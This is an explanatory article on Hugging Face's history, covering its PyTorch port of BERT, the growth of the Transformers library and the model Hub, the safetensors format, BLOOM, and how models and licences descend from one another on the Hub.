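Hugging Face called its version an "op-for-op" (operation-for-operation) reimplementation in the PyPI documentation for *PyTorch Pretrained BERT*. A neural network is a long series of calculations, and the developers wrote a PyTorch equivalent of each one in the same order. If they got every step right, Google's weights would produce the same results in the new code, and nobody would have to pay for the training again.

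The weights needed converting because frameworks store them differently. Take a tiny layer with two inputs, 1 and 10, and four weights. TensorFlow keeps the weights in a table with one row per input:

| | To output A | To output B |
|---|---|---|
| From input 1 | 1 | 2 |
| From input 2 | 3 | 4 |

Output A is 1×1 + 10×3 = 31, and output B is 1×2 + 10×4 = 42. PyTorch expects one row per output. If a programmer copies the table without swapping its rows and columns, PyTorch calculates 1×1 + 10×2 = 21 and 1×3 + 10×4 = 43. The table is still the right size, so the program runs but gives wrong answers. Such a mistake can be hard to spot in a model with 110 million weights, like the smaller of Google's two main versions of BERT.

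Hugging Face supplied a script that did the conversion. It read the settings file, built an empty PyTorch model of the right shape, copied in Google's weights and saved the result. Users only had to run it once.

The developers then put the same text through both versions and measured the differences after every layer, which came to less than a millionth. Differences this small are normal because computers round numbers. The developers also fine-tuned their version on SQuAD to check that it learned as well as the original. In the table below, "exact match" is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, while F1 also gives credit for answers that share some words with the reference.

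| SQuAD score | Google's code | Hugging Face's port |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, exact match | 81.25 | 81.22 |
| BERT-Base, F1 | 88.41 | 88.52 |
| BERT-Large, exact match | 84.39 | 84.57 |
| BERT-Large, F1 | 90.87 | 91.04 |

The small gaps don't mean either version is better, because fine-tuning involves some randomness. Google wrote that its own F1 for BERT-Large usually varied between about 90.5 and 91. The layer-by-layer comparison is the stricter test of the arithmetic, since two slightly different models could get similar benchmark scores. The benchmark shows that the port worked for the job people wanted it for.

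Hugging Face also made BERT easier to run for people who didn't have Google's hardware. Google had warned that GPUs with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory couldn't reproduce most of its BERT-Large results, because too few examples fitted in memory at once. Hugging Face's scripts could process a batch of examples in small portions, add up the corrections to the weights, and apply them together at the end. With this and other techniques, the team fine-tuned BERT-Large in 18 hours on a server with four GPUs that it described as "pretty old now".

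### From one model to a library

After the port, the company kept adding models from other laboratories. OpenAI released the small version of GPT-2 in February 2019, and Hugging Face released a PyTorch version within about a week, according to Synced's *PyTorch Reimplementation of OpenAI GPT-2 Small Model Released*. By then 3,700 people had starred the project on GitHub, which is roughly like bookmarking it. Synced still described Hugging Face as "a social AI and chatbot startup".

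The library changed its name twice as it outgrew the old ones:

| Name | Period | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| pytorch-pretrained-bert | November 2018 to mid-2019 | BERT, then GPT, Transformer-XL and GPT-2; ten sets of weights by the end |
| pytorch-transformers | Mid-2019 | XLNet and XLM added; 27 sets of weights at launch |
| Transformers | From autumn 2019 | More than 30 sets of weights; works with PyTorch and TensorFlow |

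The 17 additional sets listed in *Name change*, Hugging Face's release notes for the first renaming, include eight for XLM, a Facebook model for several languages, and a German BERT that the company Deepset had trained and contributed. Hugging Face soon added its own model, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that it made by training a small network to imitate the large one. PyTorch's page for the library lists DistilBERT alongside seven other families of models from Google, OpenAI, Facebook and university researchers.

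The library had started as a way to avoid TensorFlow, but by its last renaming it supported TensorFlow as well. Hugging Face dropped that support in version 5, which it announced in December 2025.

### One way to load every model

Research teams normally publish code in their own style. Somebody who wanted to compare BERT with GPT-2 had to learn two sets of commands and prepare the text in two ways. Wolf, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *Transformers*, explain how the library reduced this work. Every model has the same three parts:

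- The **configuration** lists the model's dimensions and settings. One version of BERT has 12 layers, represents each token by 768 numbers and knows 28,996 different tokens.
- The **tokenizer** cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the model's vocabulary. Every model needs its own, because token 2,023 may be "this" in one vocabulary and something unrelated in another.
- The **model** contains the network itself. The main network is the same for many tasks, and a small final part, called a head, turns its results into whatever the task requires, such as a category or the next word.

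The programmer loads each part with the command from_pretrained() and a name such as "bert-base-cased". At first the programmer also had to state the model's type. The library then added "Auto" classes, which determine the type from the name, according to Hugging Face's documentation, so the same line of code could load BERT or GPT-2.

This made models easy to swap. In a guest post on Google's TensorFlow blog in November 2019, Hugging Face published a short script for fine-tuning BERT. A programmer could switch to the smaller DistilBERT by changing two lines.

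Wolf, Debut and their co-authors credit Google's earlier code for the design's division into three parts, and a library from the Allen Institute for AI for the idea of keeping downloaded models on the user's disk. They added a rule that the code for each model should stay close to the original, and tested that it performed as well.

They also argued that sharing models saves money. RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of BERT, would have cost about $100,000 to train on rented Amazon computers. If one laboratory pays that and shares the weights, thousands of others don't have to. But sharing saves much less if every user first has to spend a week getting unfamiliar code to run.

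### One sentence through a classifier

*Behind the pipeline*, part of Hugging Face's online course, follows two sentences, one of them "I hate this so much!", through a program that classifies remarks as positive or negative. The program uses a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on film reviews.

**Text to tokens.** The tokenizer puts the sentence into lower case, splits it into six tokens and adds a marker at each end. It then looks up their numbers:

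| start | i | hate | this | so | much | ! | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1045 | 5223 | 2023 | 2061 | 2172 | 999 | 102 |

Less common words may need several tokens. The other sentence in the example contains "HuggingFace", which becomes "hugging" and "face".

The model replaces each token's number with a list of 768 numbers and passes the lists through its layers, which add information from the surrounding text. The head then reduces the result to two scores, 4.1692 for negative and −3.3464 for positive.

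**Scores to probabilities.** The program converts the scores into shares with the formula that DeepMoji used to weigh words:

P(negative) = exp(4.1692) / [exp(4.1692) + exp(−3.3464)] = 64.66 / (64.66 + 0.035) ≈ 0.9995

**Probabilities to a label.** The configuration records that the first score stands for "NEGATIVE". The program returns that word with a probability of 99.95%.

The library can do all this with two lines of code. The percentage is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, though, and it can be badly wrong. A model trained on film reviews may give just as high a percentage when it misclassifies a sarcastic email to a garden centre.

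### How widely people used it

In October 2019 Wolf, Debut and their co-authors counted more than 200 research papers that reported using the library and more than 120 outside contributors. They found the papers by searching for the word "huggingface", so the count may include some that only mentioned the company. A month later Hugging Face wrote in its TensorFlow post that more than a thousand companies used the library in production, including Apple, Microsoft's search engine Bing, and the British bank Monzo. Finkle's *There's a Code for That*, a 2020 page for Nvidia's podcast, gives a similar total and adds the writing assistant Grammarly to the named users. Hugging Face didn't explain how it counted the companies, which are difficult to count because anyone can download the free software without signing up.

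Growth was much faster after that. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) compares the library with version 4, which first appeared in November 2020:

| | November 2020 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Installations per day | 20,000 | More than 3 million |
| Types of model supported | 40 | More than 400 |
| Compatible models on the Hub | About 1,000 | More than 750,000 |

The library had passed 1.2 billion total installations. At 3 million a day, it would take only 400 days to reach that number, so a large share must be recent. The total includes many repeat installations by the same users, because companies often set up servers automatically and reinstall the software each time. One team can account for thousands.

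The number of compatible models has since passed 1 million, according to Hugging Face's current documentation, *Transformers*. According to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the company added support on 29 October 2026 for Mistral Large 4, a French model with a trillion weights. That is about 9,000 times as many weights as in the smaller BERT model that Wolf ported in 2018.

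Some researchers want the library to do less for them. One commenter on the version 5 announcement called it "pure control" and wanted direct access to each model's PyTorch code without the layers Hugging Face puts around it.

### Did Hugging Face open-source its chatbot?

A common short account of the company's history, that it open-sourced the model behind its chatbot and then changed course, is partly true but leaves out the most important step and gets the order wrong.

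Hugging Face began releasing software from its chatbot in 2017, starting with NeuralCoref and torchMoji. But it remained a chatbot company, and was still promoting its AI friend in July 2018 and March 2019. Its release of BERT, a model Google had designed and trained, was the one that attracted large numbers of developers.

The founders' words have probably encouraged the simpler version of the story. Wolf, Debut and their co-authors write that Transformers grew out of "internals tools used at HuggingFace", and Wolf told Sharma that the company began by sharing "some of our research code". Both statements make sense if they refer to the GPT port, which the team had used for its competition chatbot and later merged with the BERT code to make the library. Releasing that code was much less than publishing the app's whole system, which included many models and canned jokes.

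The company eventually released something close to a complete chatbot model when it published the code and weights from its work for the ConvAI2 competition. But the public code used the Transformers library, so it can't have been the library's starting point. The competition's rules also required winning teams to publish their training code.

Other accounts leave out the chatbot. The guest biography in Weights & Biases' *Clément Delangue — The Power of the Open Source Community* says Hugging Face started "as an open source NLP library". NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language.

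The change has no single date, but the founders probably decided to bet on open source in 2019, several months or more after the BERT port. Wolf told Sharma that they made the decision when it was time to raise their Series A, the $15 million round announced that December. In October, seven months after Delangue's podcast interview about the chatbot, Wolf, Debut and their co-authors still wrote about the company's "conversational agent, *Talking Dog*" in the present tense. In November, the company introduced itself on the TensorFlow blog as "the leading NLP startup" and didn't mention a chatbot.

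### Why the company changed

Both founders who have told the story give developer demand as the reason. Delangue describes his surprise at the reaction to Wolf's tweet. Wolf called the change "organic" and BERT "the real game-changer", and said that the company had never seen such a passionate response. Evidence from the time supports this explanation, which founders tend to favor in hindsight. Within a year of the port, researchers were citing the library, outsiders were contributing code, and other language-processing libraries were building on it, all of which gave the company a stronger reason to change its business than a thousand likes.

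Hugging Face's work on the chatbot helps explain why it could respond so quickly. The team had already ported DeepMoji and GPT to PyTorch, so BERT was at least its third port in little more than a year. It had also run language models for real users. These skills don't explain why the company changed direction, since plenty of other people could port a model, as Kobayashi did the same week. Hugging Face stood out because it kept adding new models that worked with the same commands.

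The founders say much less about the weakness of the chatbot business. The app had no known income, and its growth seems to have slowed. By the company's own message counts, daily traffic rose only about 20% between the first half of 2018 and the months up to March 2019, even though the company had added new places to chat. This gave the company little to show investors, since the app was free and there was no plan to charge for it.

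Developer demand is the best-supported explanation for Hugging Face's move into open-source libraries. The company does not seem to have made the change out of necessity. Delangue said in 2018 that it had enough money for the next few years, and it kept the chatbot app running while the library grew. The chatbot's poor prospects probably made the choice easier, since the founders had no revenue to lose.

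## How did the library grow into a place to host models?

When a programmer loaded BERT with the Transformers library, the code had to download several hundred megabytes of weights, so Hugging Face kept copies of well-known models in storage it rented from Amazon. At first the company chose which models to store there, and users who had fine-tuned a model had no comparable way to share it. *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025), Hugging Face's history of the Hub's software, describes researchers sharing models through broken Google Drive links.

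### The first uploads

Hugging Face opened its storage to users in late 2019. From version 2.2.2 of Transformers, anyone with an account could upload a folder of weights, settings and tokenizer files with one command, according to Hugging Face's *Model upload and sharing*. Others could then load the model by its username and folder name, as in "username/pretrained_model", with the same line of code that loaded BERT. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Hub's download records, also dates the Hub's start to 2019. Four of its nine authors work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to records that outsiders can't see.

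Wolf and colleagues wrote in a later version of their paper on Transformers that the Hub had 2,097 user models by mid-2020. Hugging Face's announcement of version 5 gives only about 1,000 compatible models for November 2020. The paper's figure is probably better because it is exact and dates from the time.

Some early users published models on the Hub, while others only wanted a working model. The Allen Institute for AI used the Hub to distribute SciBERT, a model for scientific text, during a research challenge on COVID-19. Plotly, a company that makes data dashboards, wanted to summarise documents automatically. It found a suitable model on the Hub and used it without training anything.

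The storage system soon proved bad at keeping old versions and slow at listing a growing number of models. On 10 November 2020 the company moved every model into its own Git repository. The release notes, Hugging Face's *huggingface/transformers* (2020), describe the design as "one model = one repo". Developers could now see who had changed what, and the company could add private models. A program could also request a fixed version of a model, so that its results would not change when a developer replaced the weights.

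### Datasets and applications

Research groups also formatted their training data in incompatible ways. In 2020 Hugging Face copied Google's TensorFlow Datasets and developed it into its own library, called Datasets. One line of code fetches a dataset and turns it into a table with labelled columns. The library reads rows from the disk as the program needs them, so a laptop can work with a table larger than its memory. *Datasets* (Lhoest, Villanova del Moral and colleagues, 2021) reports that after a year the library had more than 650 datasets from over 250 contributors.

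The library originally stored very little data. For each dataset, a contributor wrote a short program that downloaded the files from the original authors' server and converted them. If the authors took their files down, the dataset became unavailable. In the summer of 2021 Hugging Face began letting users upload the data itself to a repository on the Hub, and by the end of that summer it listed 1,400 public datasets.

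That summer, the company also tested Spaces, a free service for hosting small applications. Hugging Face dates the full launch to October 2021. Developers could build these applications with Gradio, a free tool that turns a few lines of Python into a web page with boxes and buttons. Gradio had begun at Stanford in 2019. In the announcement that Hugging Face (2021) published on 21 December, one of Gradio's founders recalls needing a doctor to test a medical image model. The doctor didn't know Python and couldn't easily run the model on his own images.

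Hugging Face bought Gradio that month. By then, people had built more than 300,000 demonstrations with it. The company's new service, Spaces, already supported Gradio before the purchase, as Hugging Face's *Showcase Your Projects in Spaces using Gradio* (2021) explained in October.

### One model from upload to use

Suppose the garden centre publishes its email sorter, a fine-tuned BERT with 110 million weights. At four bytes each, the weights take up 440 megabytes.

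The programmer opens an account, creates an access token (a password for programs) and logs in from the command line, as Hugging Face's *Sharing* describes. She then creates a repository, say "gardencentre/email-sorter", and uploads the settings, the tokenizer and the weights.

Git handles the first two easily, but it was designed for program code and works poorly with huge files. The Hub therefore keeps the weights in separate storage and puts only a short text file, called a pointer, in the Git repository. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer records the real file's size and SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint calculated from the contents. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so a program can check that it has received the right file.

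The Hub originally stored large files with Git LFS, a common add-on to Git. In a Hugging Face (2024) post published on 8 August, Chaumond explains that the company chose LFS in 2020 because it was fairly well known, but expected to replace it eventually. By 2024 the Hub held 12 petabytes in LFS and only 7.3 terabytes in ordinary Git storage, about 1,600 times less. LFS detected that a file had changed but not where, so someone who added one row to a 10-gigabyte table had to upload all 10 gigabytes again.

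The 2024 post announced the purchase of XetHub, a Seattle start-up whose founders had built machine-learning infrastructure at Apple. Its system cuts files into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and transfers only those not already stored. The 10-gigabyte table makes about 156,000 chunks, and adding a row changes only a few of them. The saving is smaller when training has changed weights throughout a file. By October 2025 Hugging Face had moved more than 77 petabytes in 6 million repositories to the new system. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* still recommends keeping each file under 200 gigabytes, which means splitting a model like BLOOM, with 352 gigabytes of weights, into several files.

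Next, the programmer writes a **model card**, the page that visitors see first. She should describe what the model does, what data she trained it on and where it tends to fail, and warn that it learned from one shop's customers. She also states a licence, which determines whether other people may use the model commercially or publish altered versions.

Many publishers skip this work. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 159,000 models. Only 32% of them specified a licence, 18% reported anything about bias and 14% disclosed the training datasets. A company can't be sure it is allowed to use a model that has no licence.

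The programmer can make the repository public or private. She can also "gate" it, so that anyone can read the page but must log in and accept her conditions before downloading the files. Meta has gated its Llama models this way.

Somebody at another garden centre can now download the model by typing "hf download gardencentre/email-sorter" or by giving Transformers the name "gardencentre/email-sorter". The files are saved in a folder called a cache. Since June 2022, different libraries have been able to share one cache that keeps track of versions. If the programmer later corrects a spelling mistake in the model card, the other garden centre can fetch the new page without downloading the unchanged 440 megabytes of weights again.

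### Why a file of weights can be dangerous

PyTorch traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python follows them when it loads the file. One instruction imports a function by name, and another runs that function with input from the file. Normally, the function might assemble a table of weights, but an attacker can name one that runs any Python code, including code that steals passwords.

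Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates the trick with a harmless file that prints a taunt when someone opens it, then returns the expected data. If the hidden code printed nothing, the victim would see the model load normally.

The Hub scans uploaded pickle files without running them. It reads the list of functions that each file would import and highlights suspicious ones on the website. Hugging Face warns that the scan isn't foolproof, since it relies on somebody having judged correctly which functions are safe.

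The company's better answer was a new format, **safetensors**, which has no instructions to follow. The file starts with a header that lists each table of weights, and the rest is raw numbers. For a tiny layer with four weights, the header would say roughly this:

- name: layer1
- type: 32-bit numbers
- shape: 2 rows, 2 columns
- position: bytes 0 to 16

The program that opens the file copies those 16 bytes into a two-by-two table. If that program has no bugs, the worst an attacker can do with the numbers is make the model give bad answers.

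To check for such bugs, Hugging Face and two other AI organisations, EleutherAI and Stability AI, hired the security company Trail of Bits. The company delivered its report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues), in May 2023. The auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. They did find imprecise wording in the specification and missing checks that allowed "polyglot" files, which different programs can read as different formats. The developers fixed both problems.

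Safetensors also loaded models faster, by around 100 times on an ordinary processor according to EleutherAI, and let a program read only the part of a model it needed. This probably helped its adoption by giving people who didn't worry about security a reason to switch. It is now the Hub's default format. In April 2026 Hugging Face handed the project's trademark and governance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). Nvidia should therefore not gain ownership of the format by buying the company.

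People still use pickle files, though, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) calls this a pervasive security problem. Safetensors also can't protect users from separate program code in a repository. Some unusual models need such code, and Transformers runs it only if the user explicitly allows it.

### How the Hub grew

Useful models draw people to the Hub, and some of those people fine-tune the models and publish the results, which attract more visitors. For example, in March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models, about 4% of all public models on the site. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps these relationships as family trees, with a pretrained model at the root and its adapted versions as branches.

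Other libraries brought in more users. In late 2020 Hugging Face began moving the code for uploads and downloads out of Transformers and into a separate library, huggingface_hub, so that other developers could build on it. By the end of summer 2021, people could publish models from spaCy, a popular language-processing library, and SpeechBrain, a library for audio. By October 2025 more than 200,000 projects on GitHub depended on huggingface_hub. The company writes that most outside libraries added support without its involvement.

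It also recruited publishers directly. In July 2021 nearly 800 people took part in an event where Google lent them its AI chips for free. They produced more than 170 models, 22 datasets and 38 applications.

*Learning From the Best* (2026) gives the most exact count of models, based on a program that went through the Hub's entire public listing. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) gives rounded totals for 2023.

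| Date | Models | Datasets | Applications | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | 2,097 | – | – | – | Wolf and colleagues |
| End of summer 2021 | Over 16,000 | 1,400 | – | – | Hugging Face |
| October 2023 | 371,000 | 73,000 | 133,000 | – | *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* |
| August 2024 | 1.3 million | 450,000 | 680,000 | – | Hugging Face |
| Late 2025 | Over 2 million | Over 500,000 | Over 1 million | 13 million | Hugging Face; users from its 2026 report |
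| 28 February 2026 | 2,669,509 | – | – | – | *Learning From the Best* |
| September 2026 | Over 3 million | Over 500,000 | Over 1 million | Over 18 million | Huang |

The 2024 figures probably include private repositories, while the 2025 figures cover only public ones. Hugging Face says including private repositories roughly doubles the totals, which would explain why the number of datasets seems to have barely grown in more than a year.

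Published totals for 2026 also differ. TechCentral.ie reported "more than two million" models in September, a figure that was already out of date. The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models* (2026) gives both 3 million and 4 million. Huang's figure of "more than 3 million" best fits the February count.

The number of models on the platform doubled about every five months between mid-2020 and the end of summer 2021. It kept up nearly the same pace until October 2023, then slowed to a doubling about every ten months. TechCentral.ie credits ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, with the platform's sharp rise, but judging by the model counts, the platform was already growing just as fast before then. ChatGPT may well have helped to sustain that pace, since growth usually slows as a site gets bigger. It may have had a larger effect on the number of users,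 but there are too few early user counts to tell.

### Why TensorFlow Hub did not become the meeting place

Google had a catalogue of pretrained models before Hugging Face did. It announced TensorFlow Hub in March 2018, eight months before Wolf ported BERT. The catalogue came from one of the world's leading AI laboratories, offered models for text, images and sound, and let programmers load one with a single command.

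TensorFlow Hub's main handicap was that it supplied models only for TensorFlow, when many researchers preferred PyTorch. PyTorch had its own catalogue, Torch Hub, but its models worked only in PyTorch. Hugging Face's models could move between the two frameworks, so developers didn't have to choose a framework before choosing a model.

Publishing a model was also easier on Hugging Face. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* describes it as the only one of the most popular model hubs that let people publish without a review. A student who had fine-tuned a model for Swahili could put it online the same day. Reviewing each model usually makes a catalogue's entries better, but the catalogue can't easily grow to millions of models, and most users have no reason to think of it as theirs.

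The Hub also benefited from starting out narrower than Google's catalogue. Wolf and colleagues note that it originally held only transformer models for language. Since these shared the same basic parts, the website could run each one automatically and add a box where visitors could try it. This would have been much harder with unrelated models. Hugging Face expanded to images, audio and other libraries once it had many regular users.

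No one has tested which of these differences mattered most. The framework problem seems the strongest explanation for the early years, when most users were researchers, and open publishing better explains the platform's later scale. Open publishing has also led to missing licences and risky pickle files, and it let attackers use the platform in early 2026 to distribute malware for Android phones.

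### BigScience and BLOOM

In April 2021, Hugging Face and other groups launched BigScience, a workshop whose participants set out to build a large language model in public. At the time, companies kept the largest models to themselves. OpenAI had described GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, and sold access to it, but had not released the weights.

The participants split into working groups and used Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. By September they had finished a first English-language model with 13 billion weights and were deciding on the design of the next. They had also applied for 2.5 million hours of GPU time (about 285 years on one GPU), which was half of the project's computing budget.

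The result was BLOOM, a multilingual model released in July 2022. Anyone could download it, subject to its licence. It had 176 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-3, and researchers could examine it directly instead of sending questions to a company's server.

BLOOM improved Hugging Face's reputation more than its traffic. The all-time download rankings by Longpre and colleagues include neither BLOOM among the top ten models nor BigScience among the top ten developers. This is unsurprising given the model's size. But the project showed that the company could organise a large scientific collaboration as well as host models.

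### The big laboratories arrive

The image generator Stable Diffusion came out a month after BLOOM and reached many more people. They could run it on a good home computer and adapt it to draw a particular character or style, and many put their versions on the Hub. Longpre and colleagues found that models of this type went from under 1% of downloads to 20% within about a year.

Meta did something similar for language models with Llama. So many other models were built on Meta's that they dominated the Hub's list of most-liked models until DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released R1 in January 2025. R1 then took first place. Likes measure attention more than use, but other laboratories wanted that attention. Baidu went from no releases on the Hub in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each published eight to nine times as much as before.

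By then a laboratory had practical reasons to publish on the Hub even if it could afford its own website. Programs such as vLLM, which companies use to run models for many users at once, can fetch a model from the Hub by name. If a laboratory put its weights elsewhere, its customers would have to download them by hand. It would also miss out on the volunteers who quickly make smaller versions of models for home computers.

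Developers now often disclose less about how they made their models. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Their figures cover the most popular models, so the drop reflects a change in what people mainly use, not just an increase in careless uploads.

Nvidia became a major publisher too. In March 2026, about six months before the sale agreement, Hugging Face compared how many repositories the big technology companies were creating and named Nvidia "the strongest contributor". The number of repositories is a poor measure of quality, since a company can publish one model in several sizes and formats, each in its own repository. But it shows that Nvidia was already using the Hub heavily to distribute its own models.

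## Why is it called the "GitHub of AI", and how well does the comparison hold?

Journalists and investors had been comparing the Hub with GitHub for years by the time Nvidia became a major publisher on it. The comparison explains much of how the Hub looks and why people gather there. It fits the models less well, because nobody can read or combine files of weights the way programmers read and combine code.

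### Where the phrase came from

Other start-ups had the label first. In April 2018, when Hugging Face was still making its chatbot, the headline *Comet.ML is the GitHub for Machine Learning Models* (Dar, 2018) applied it to Comet, a New York company whose software records experiments. A programmer adds tracking code to a training program, and Comet saves the code, settings and results of each run. A year later Comet's founder was using the comparison himself, according to FirstMark's *Issues, Challenges, & Solutions for ML Teams*. VentureBeat's report on an $11 million investment in Determined AI, which made software for managing training, includes a similar comparison. GeekWire likened XetHub to GitHub before Hugging Face bought it.

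These companies were all responding to Git's poor fit for machine learning. Git had trouble with large files, and Replicate, another AI company, complained that it also had no proper place for test results and couldn't record anything automatically from inside a training program. Comet and Determined AI mainly helped people develop models, while Hugging Face gave them somewhere to publish the models afterwards.

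People were using the phrase for Hugging Face by 9 May 2022, when the company announced a $100 million funding round (SiliconANGLE, *AI startup Hugging Face raises $100M in funding at $2B valuation*, 2022). VentureBeat wrote that "many, including CEO Clement Delangue," called it the "GitHub of machine learning", and Delangue said he thought the analogy was accurate. The word "many" suggests that the phrase was already in use, so it's unclear who used it first.

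The comparison spread quickly after the announcement. Lux Capital, the round's lead investor, wrote in *The emoji helping the machine learning community learn faster* that Hugging Face was as central to AI researchers as GitHub was to software developers. On 25 May 2022, the comparison appeared in the title of a Metacast podcast, *Clement Delangue of Hugging Face on building the GitHub of machine learning*.

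"AI" began to replace "machine learning" in the phrase the following year. A 2023 Quartz article was originally headlined *A startup called Hugging Face is becoming the GitHub of AI*. That headline survives elsewhere, but the one on Quartz's own site no longer mentions GitHub. Delangue told Gil that people could think of his company as "some sort of a GitHub for AI".

Investors had reason to like the comparison, since Microsoft had bought GitHub in 2018, but some took it more literally than others. Salesforce Ventures writes that Hugging Face is "building the GitHub for AI and ML", while Sequoia writes only that it can be "loosely analogized to GitHub".

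### What the Hub has in common with GitHub

Delangue told Gil that companies use GitHub to host, share, test and work together on code, and that they use Hugging Face to do the same with "machine learning artifacts", meaning models, datasets and demonstrations. Both sites have repositories that keep their history, public profiles, discussion and proposed changes, and both offer free public use and paid services for companies. The comparison also implies that Hugging Face is hard to leave because everyone else is there.

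Hugging Face's profiles and pricing closely match GitHub's. An organisation has a page that displays its repositories, and its administrators decide what each member can change, according to Hugging Face's documentation. Visitors can like a model, much as they star a project on GitHub. The public service is free, but companies can pay for extras such as single sign-on, which lets employees use their normal work login, and audit logs, which record who did what. GitHub sells similar controls.

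The Hub also connects its repositories more closely than GitHub does. A model's page can link to the dataset its developer trained it on, the model it came from and applications that use it. SOM Research, a software research group, says this interaction between repositories distinguishes the Hub from ordinary code-hosting sites.

On both sites, popular projects tend to have better documentation. *Learning From the Best* examined 66,909 models that were at least six months old, took up at least 300 mebibytes and had at least two likes. The two-like minimum excluded 93% of the 967,002 models that met the other conditions. Compared with the least popular 80%, the most popular tenth had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers.

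The researchers then trained a program to recognise popular models from 31 features, including the length of the card and the number of files. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it would rank them correctly about 86% of the time for downloads and 85% for likes, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse when trained on one type of publisher and tested on another. The study can't show that a longer card attracts users, because large laboratories have both the staff to write documentation and a famous name that may attract users anyway.

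### Why weights don't behave like code

Suppose the garden centre's programmer changes a handwritten rule so that it looks for "return" as well as "refund". GitHub shows the old line next to the new one, so a colleague can judge the change in seconds.

If she fine-tunes the email sorter on 200 more complaints instead, training may slightly alter most of its 110 million weights. The Hub keeps the old version too, but a line-by-line comparison would be an enormous list of changes such as 0.0213 to 0.0217. To learn whether the model had become better at spotting sarcasm or worse at spotting orders, the colleague would have to run both versions on a set of emails and compare the results.

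Combining two people's changes to a model is harder still. If two programmers edit different lines of the same program, Git can usually merge their changes automatically. Suppose one volunteer fine-tunes the sorter on Spanish emails and another on sarcastic ones. A weight that started at 0.50 might rise to 0.70 in the first version and fall to 0.30 in the second. Averaging the two versions would return it to 0.50, undoing both changes.

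People merge models by averaging or otherwise combining their weights. This sometimes works well, but they have to test the result to find out. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* describes merges as considerably rarer than other ways of deriving a model. Among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues studied in detail, merged models accounted for 3.8% of downloads in 2023 and 1.3% in 2025.

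This limits the **pull request**, a feature the Hub took from GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change that a repository's owner can discuss, accept or reject. *Model Share AI* lists pull requests and discussions among the Hub's "GitHub-inspired features". Pull requests work well for model cards, settings and code. For weights, the owner can accept a whole new file but can't check it by reading it.

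*When Models Meet Users* summarises a study which found that maintenance on the Hub consists mostly of managing metadata (labels such as the licence and language) and output data. As a model gets older, changes to its weights become less common relative to changes in its documentation and settings.

Hugging Face develops its own libraries on GitHub. In 2024, its GitHub page listed Transformers with 126,000 stars and 24,900 forks, which are copies people make to change the code. Programmers can send improvements from a fork back to the original, so their work accumulates in one library. On the Hub, someone who improves a model usually publishes the result as a separate model.

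### How models descend from one another

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* shows the results of this habit in family trees, based on the public metadata of 1.86 million models and the labels that name each model's parent. One tree starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. The original has 18 direct children, of which five are fine-tuned versions and 13 are quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, have descendants. Some other families extend to nearly 40 generations.

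To measure family resemblance, the researchers turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each term, and gave rarer terms more weight. They compared two lists, a and b, with a standard formula:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / [√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²)]

Here is a simplified example in which every term counts equally:

| Model | Licence | Language | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
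| Parent | Gemma | Multilingual | Text generation |
| First child | Apache 2.0 | English | Text generation |
| Second child | Apache 2.0 | English | Text generation |

The parent shares one of its three terms with each child, so its similarity to each is 1 / (√3 × √3), or 0.33. The children share all three terms with each other, so they have a similarity of 1.

The researchers found the same pattern on the Hub, where siblings were, on average, more alike than parents and children. If developers changed models in random directions, each child would resemble its parent more than its siblings. Instead, developers seem to make similar changes, such as narrowing a multilingual model to English. They also write shorter model cards, about half as long as the parent's.

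The study compared labels, so it doesn't show how similarly the models behave. Software may also explain some of the resemblance. About 30% of derived models have cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated, and tools that fill in the same text for everyone may also fill in the same labels.

Inherited mistakes are harder to fix in a fine-tuned model than in a fork, though the two are often compared. Someone who forks a program can read the code and later copy in corrections from the original. A fine-tuned model starts with everything its parent learned, including mistakes that are hard to trace to particular weights. If the parent's developer releases a corrected version, models fine-tuned from the old one don't improve until somebody repeats the fine-tuning on the new one.

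### Licences that change on the way down

More than 60% of the licences listed for models are permissive, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, which are also common for code. But the researchers counted 162 types of licence on the Hub, and many of them restrict what users may do.

In 15% of the 320,065 links between parent and child models, the two models had different licences. Most of these changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same agreement. The most common replacements on Gemma's descendants were Apache 2.0 and MIT, which have no such terms.

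Some of the 48,000 changes may be legal, so this isn't a count of violations. The researchers suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of being sued. Carelessness seems at least as likely, since developers can easily choose a familiar licence without checking the parent's. A company that relies on the label may unknowingly break the original terms.

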